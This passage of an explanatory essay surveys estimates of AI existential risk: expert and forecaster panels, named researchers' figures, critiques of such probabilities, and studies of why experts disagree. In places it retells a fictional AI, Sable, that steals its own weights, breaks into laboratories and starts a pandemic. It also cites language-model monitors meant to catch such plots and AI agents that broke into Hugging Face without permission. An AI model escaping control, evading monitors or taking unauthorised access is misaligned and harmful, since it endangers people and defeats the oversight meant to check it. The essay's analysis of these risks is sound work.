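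Estimates depend on who answers as well as on the question. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were not a random sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Since the models learned from text that includes human estimates, their answers add little to those estimates.

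### Forecasting panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. It published the results in 2023. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's announcement, reproduced on Longterm Wiki. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These questions didn't assume that anyone would build superhuman AI.

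The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, they gave a 9.7% probability to the advances that later occurred, while the experts gave 24.6%. If the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was low because they thought advanced AI was far away, this is a reason to raise it. If they thought advanced AI would be fairly safe, the faster progress doesn't show that they were wrong.

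The institute now regularly surveys a panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 carefully chosen experts. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

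| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario does assume AI at least as capable as the best humans, and the median expert still puts the danger at 10% over the rest of the century. That figure includes deaths from misuse, which the conditional claim leaves out, but it excludes a takeover that nearly everybody survives. The scenario's AI is also much less capable than the superintelligence MIRI describes, so an expert could give 10% here and a much higher figure for a machine more capable than humanity as a whole.

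In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The experts expect smaller disasters, with a median estimate of a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, compared with 35% among the general public.

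Another recent panel produced more alarming headlines, but it used a lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts, and five of them even with practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" here includes financial losses above $100 billion, so a very bad cyberattack would qualify even without superhuman AI.

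### What named people have said

Individual estimates reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is over 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

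Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several older estimates. Others come from Scher and colleagues, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

| Person | Date | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | by 2025 | 99.5% | A particular journalist dying at the hands of AI |
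| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | at least 10% | AI leading to human extinction |

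None of these figures assumes that someone builds superhuman AI. It is possible to check whether such a figure could fit the conditional claim. If AI can kill everyone only after somebody builds a superintelligence, and it does so with 90% probability once built, then a 10% risk overall implies that the chance of anyone building it is

0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 11%.

Hubinger works for a company that expects to build very powerful AI soon, so he probably doesn't think the chance is that low. A person who says 10% is therefore usually rejecting the conditional claim, although "over 10%" could mean a much higher figure.

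Some later statements express more worry and are less exact. Hinton spoke about the danger again on the BBC on 10 September 2026. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, quotes Hinton's advice to "go ask a chicken" if you wonder what it is like not to be the most intelligent species.

Unlike the others, Paul Christiano's latest statement assumes that people build superintelligence without "more robust alignment". He wrote in September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, that he expects people to lose control of it for good in that case, and that most people could then die. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. In 2023 he had given a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly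 damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. People often quote the second figure as his "p(doom)", though it covers many disasters besides takeover. His view on losing control is now close to MIRI's, but he is still much less certain about extinction, since he says only that most people "could" die.

### Whether such numbers can carry weight

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy. In a 2024 essay, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates.

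They consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does when it checks how many similar houses burnt down last year. Nobody can do that for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases and nothing else is similar enough. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use well-tested physics to work out the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of how superhuman AI would behave. The third is personal judgement. Superforecasters have shown that judgement can be accurate, but they showed it on questions such as elections, where many forecasts can be checked against results.

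Accuracy scores are little help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster thinks a certain catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another thinks 0.01%. The first gives ten years without it a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the second gives about 99.9%. Ten such years would therefore only slightly favour the second forecaster, though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after it happened.

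Undefined terms make this worse. Benthall points out that a risk combines a hazard, something exposed to it, and the ways the hazard can harm it, and that public warnings about AI often specify none of these. He asks what would count as an outcome "similarly bad" to extinction. He also thinks many scenarios really concern engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, about which AI researchers have no special knowledge. His criticism of loose talk about "AI risk" is fair, but it applies less to the conditional claim, which names both the hazard and the outcome.

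The usual reply is that people have to decide what to do anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has an objective probability of doom, but argues that informed guesses still help set priorities. Even without a number, a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

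Both sides are partly right, because some decisions require a much more precise risk estimate than others. Suppose a delay would halve the risk of catastrophe, and people judge its drawbacks to be as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe. The delay is worth it if the risk is above 2%. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey (5%) and MIRI (90%) should both support it, while the median superforecaster of 2022 (0.38%) should not. Now suppose a permanent worldwide ban would remove the risk entirely, but its drawbacks would be as bad as a 20% chance of catastrophe. MIRI should still be in favour, but the median researcher should be against. Unreliable estimates can therefore justify moderate precautions, but the case for the most drastic ones depends on knowing whether the risk is closer to 5% or 90%.

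### Reasons to stay uncertain

Poor estimates are a reason to distrust everyone's confidence, including optimists'. Some writers go further and argue, from what we know about AI, that the outcome is uncertain.

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei takes the risk of AI seeking power seriously but rejects the view that training inevitably produces it. He thinks this view mistakes a vague argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, for a proof. He also thinks that people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often a neat story about its behaviour turns out to be wrong. One hidden assumption is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency. The models his company studies are psychologically more complicated than that, and seem to pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from.

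Amodei runs a company that profits from building these systems, so he has an interest in rejecting the claim that they are almost sure to kill everyone. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives. It also isn't especially comforting, because if nobody can predict an AI's behaviour from first principles, nobody can predict from first principles that a humanlike character will stay decent. He mentions that a model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take a moral idea to the point of killing people.

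Jakub Kraus reaches a similar view by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book closely. He thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

On the first point, Kraus doubts the book's comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares liken alignment to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers, all fields where small errors can be fatal. In their online supplement, they add that superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that one could just as easily point out that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. Neither comparison settles how hard alignment is.

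His second question concerns the book's story of an AI called Sable, which steals its own weights, breaks into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees each obstacle Sable gets past as a point where people could stop a real AI. For instance, better security would make the theft harder, and cheap language models could read everything a stronger AI writes and look for signs of a plot.

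Events have begun to test Kraus's third criticism. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI rules. Kraus called this seriously implausible. By September 2026 the public was paying attention to the danger. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views, and a US senator had proposed a ban on superintelligence. But Axios also found the companies going "full speed ahead" while their leaders asked for regulation. Kraus was right that people would notice the danger, but it remains unclear whether this will change what they do.

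Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Rishi Bommasani, offer a different reason for doubt in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, society will have more time to build up its defences, which they consider badly neglected.

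This is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the models do, but a weaker reason to expect safety from a misaligned AI, which wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, gained access without any organisation granting it. The argument is stronger where it concerns skill, because a takeover would be a very open-ended task.

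### The lottery comparison

MIRI answers all such appeals by arguing that being unsure of the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't know which numbers will come up, but it would be silly for them to give winning and losing a 50% chance each. MIRI thinks a good future with superintelligence is unlikely in the same way, because only a small number of the very many possible outcomes are good.

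This argument rebuts the claim that the chances must be about even because nobody knows what will happen. It also holds if nothing pushes the result towards the outcome people want. We know a lottery player will probably lose because we know the draw gives every ticket the same chance.

Suppose, however, that there are ten million tickets and a friend who works for the lottery is trying to slip you the winning one. If the friend has a 30% chance of managing it, and you otherwise have an ordinary ticket, your chance of winning is

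0.3 + (0.7 × 0.0000001) ≈ 30%.

The outcome now depends almost entirely on how good the friend is at the job, and hardly at all on the number of losing tickets. AI developers are in the friend's position. MIRI believes their chance of success with present methods is close to zero, but it has to rely on its disputed arguments about training to show this. The lottery comparison refutes one bad reason for saying 50%, but doesn't show that the right figure is above 90%.

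### Why informed people disagree

Differing values don't seem to be the main reason people disagree about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from another speaker, the two were incompatible in 82% of pairs. For AI's effect on jobs, the share was only 37%, because many of those optimists and pessimists were talking about different things.

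The speakers seldom disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, such as a personal AI assistant that filters out another AI's attempts at persuasion, while Yampolskiy expects no second chance. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Still, the pattern fits the dispute over the conditional claim, in which both sides agree on how developers train models but draw opposite conclusions about what training will produce.

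Experts may disagree partly because some of them are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to know the fewest ideas like it. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

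Long discussion has so far hardly narrowed the disagreement, which suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation. Participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute then held weeks of structured debate between a small group of worried experts and a group of sceptics, and published the results in 2024. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150, although each group had heard the other's best arguments.
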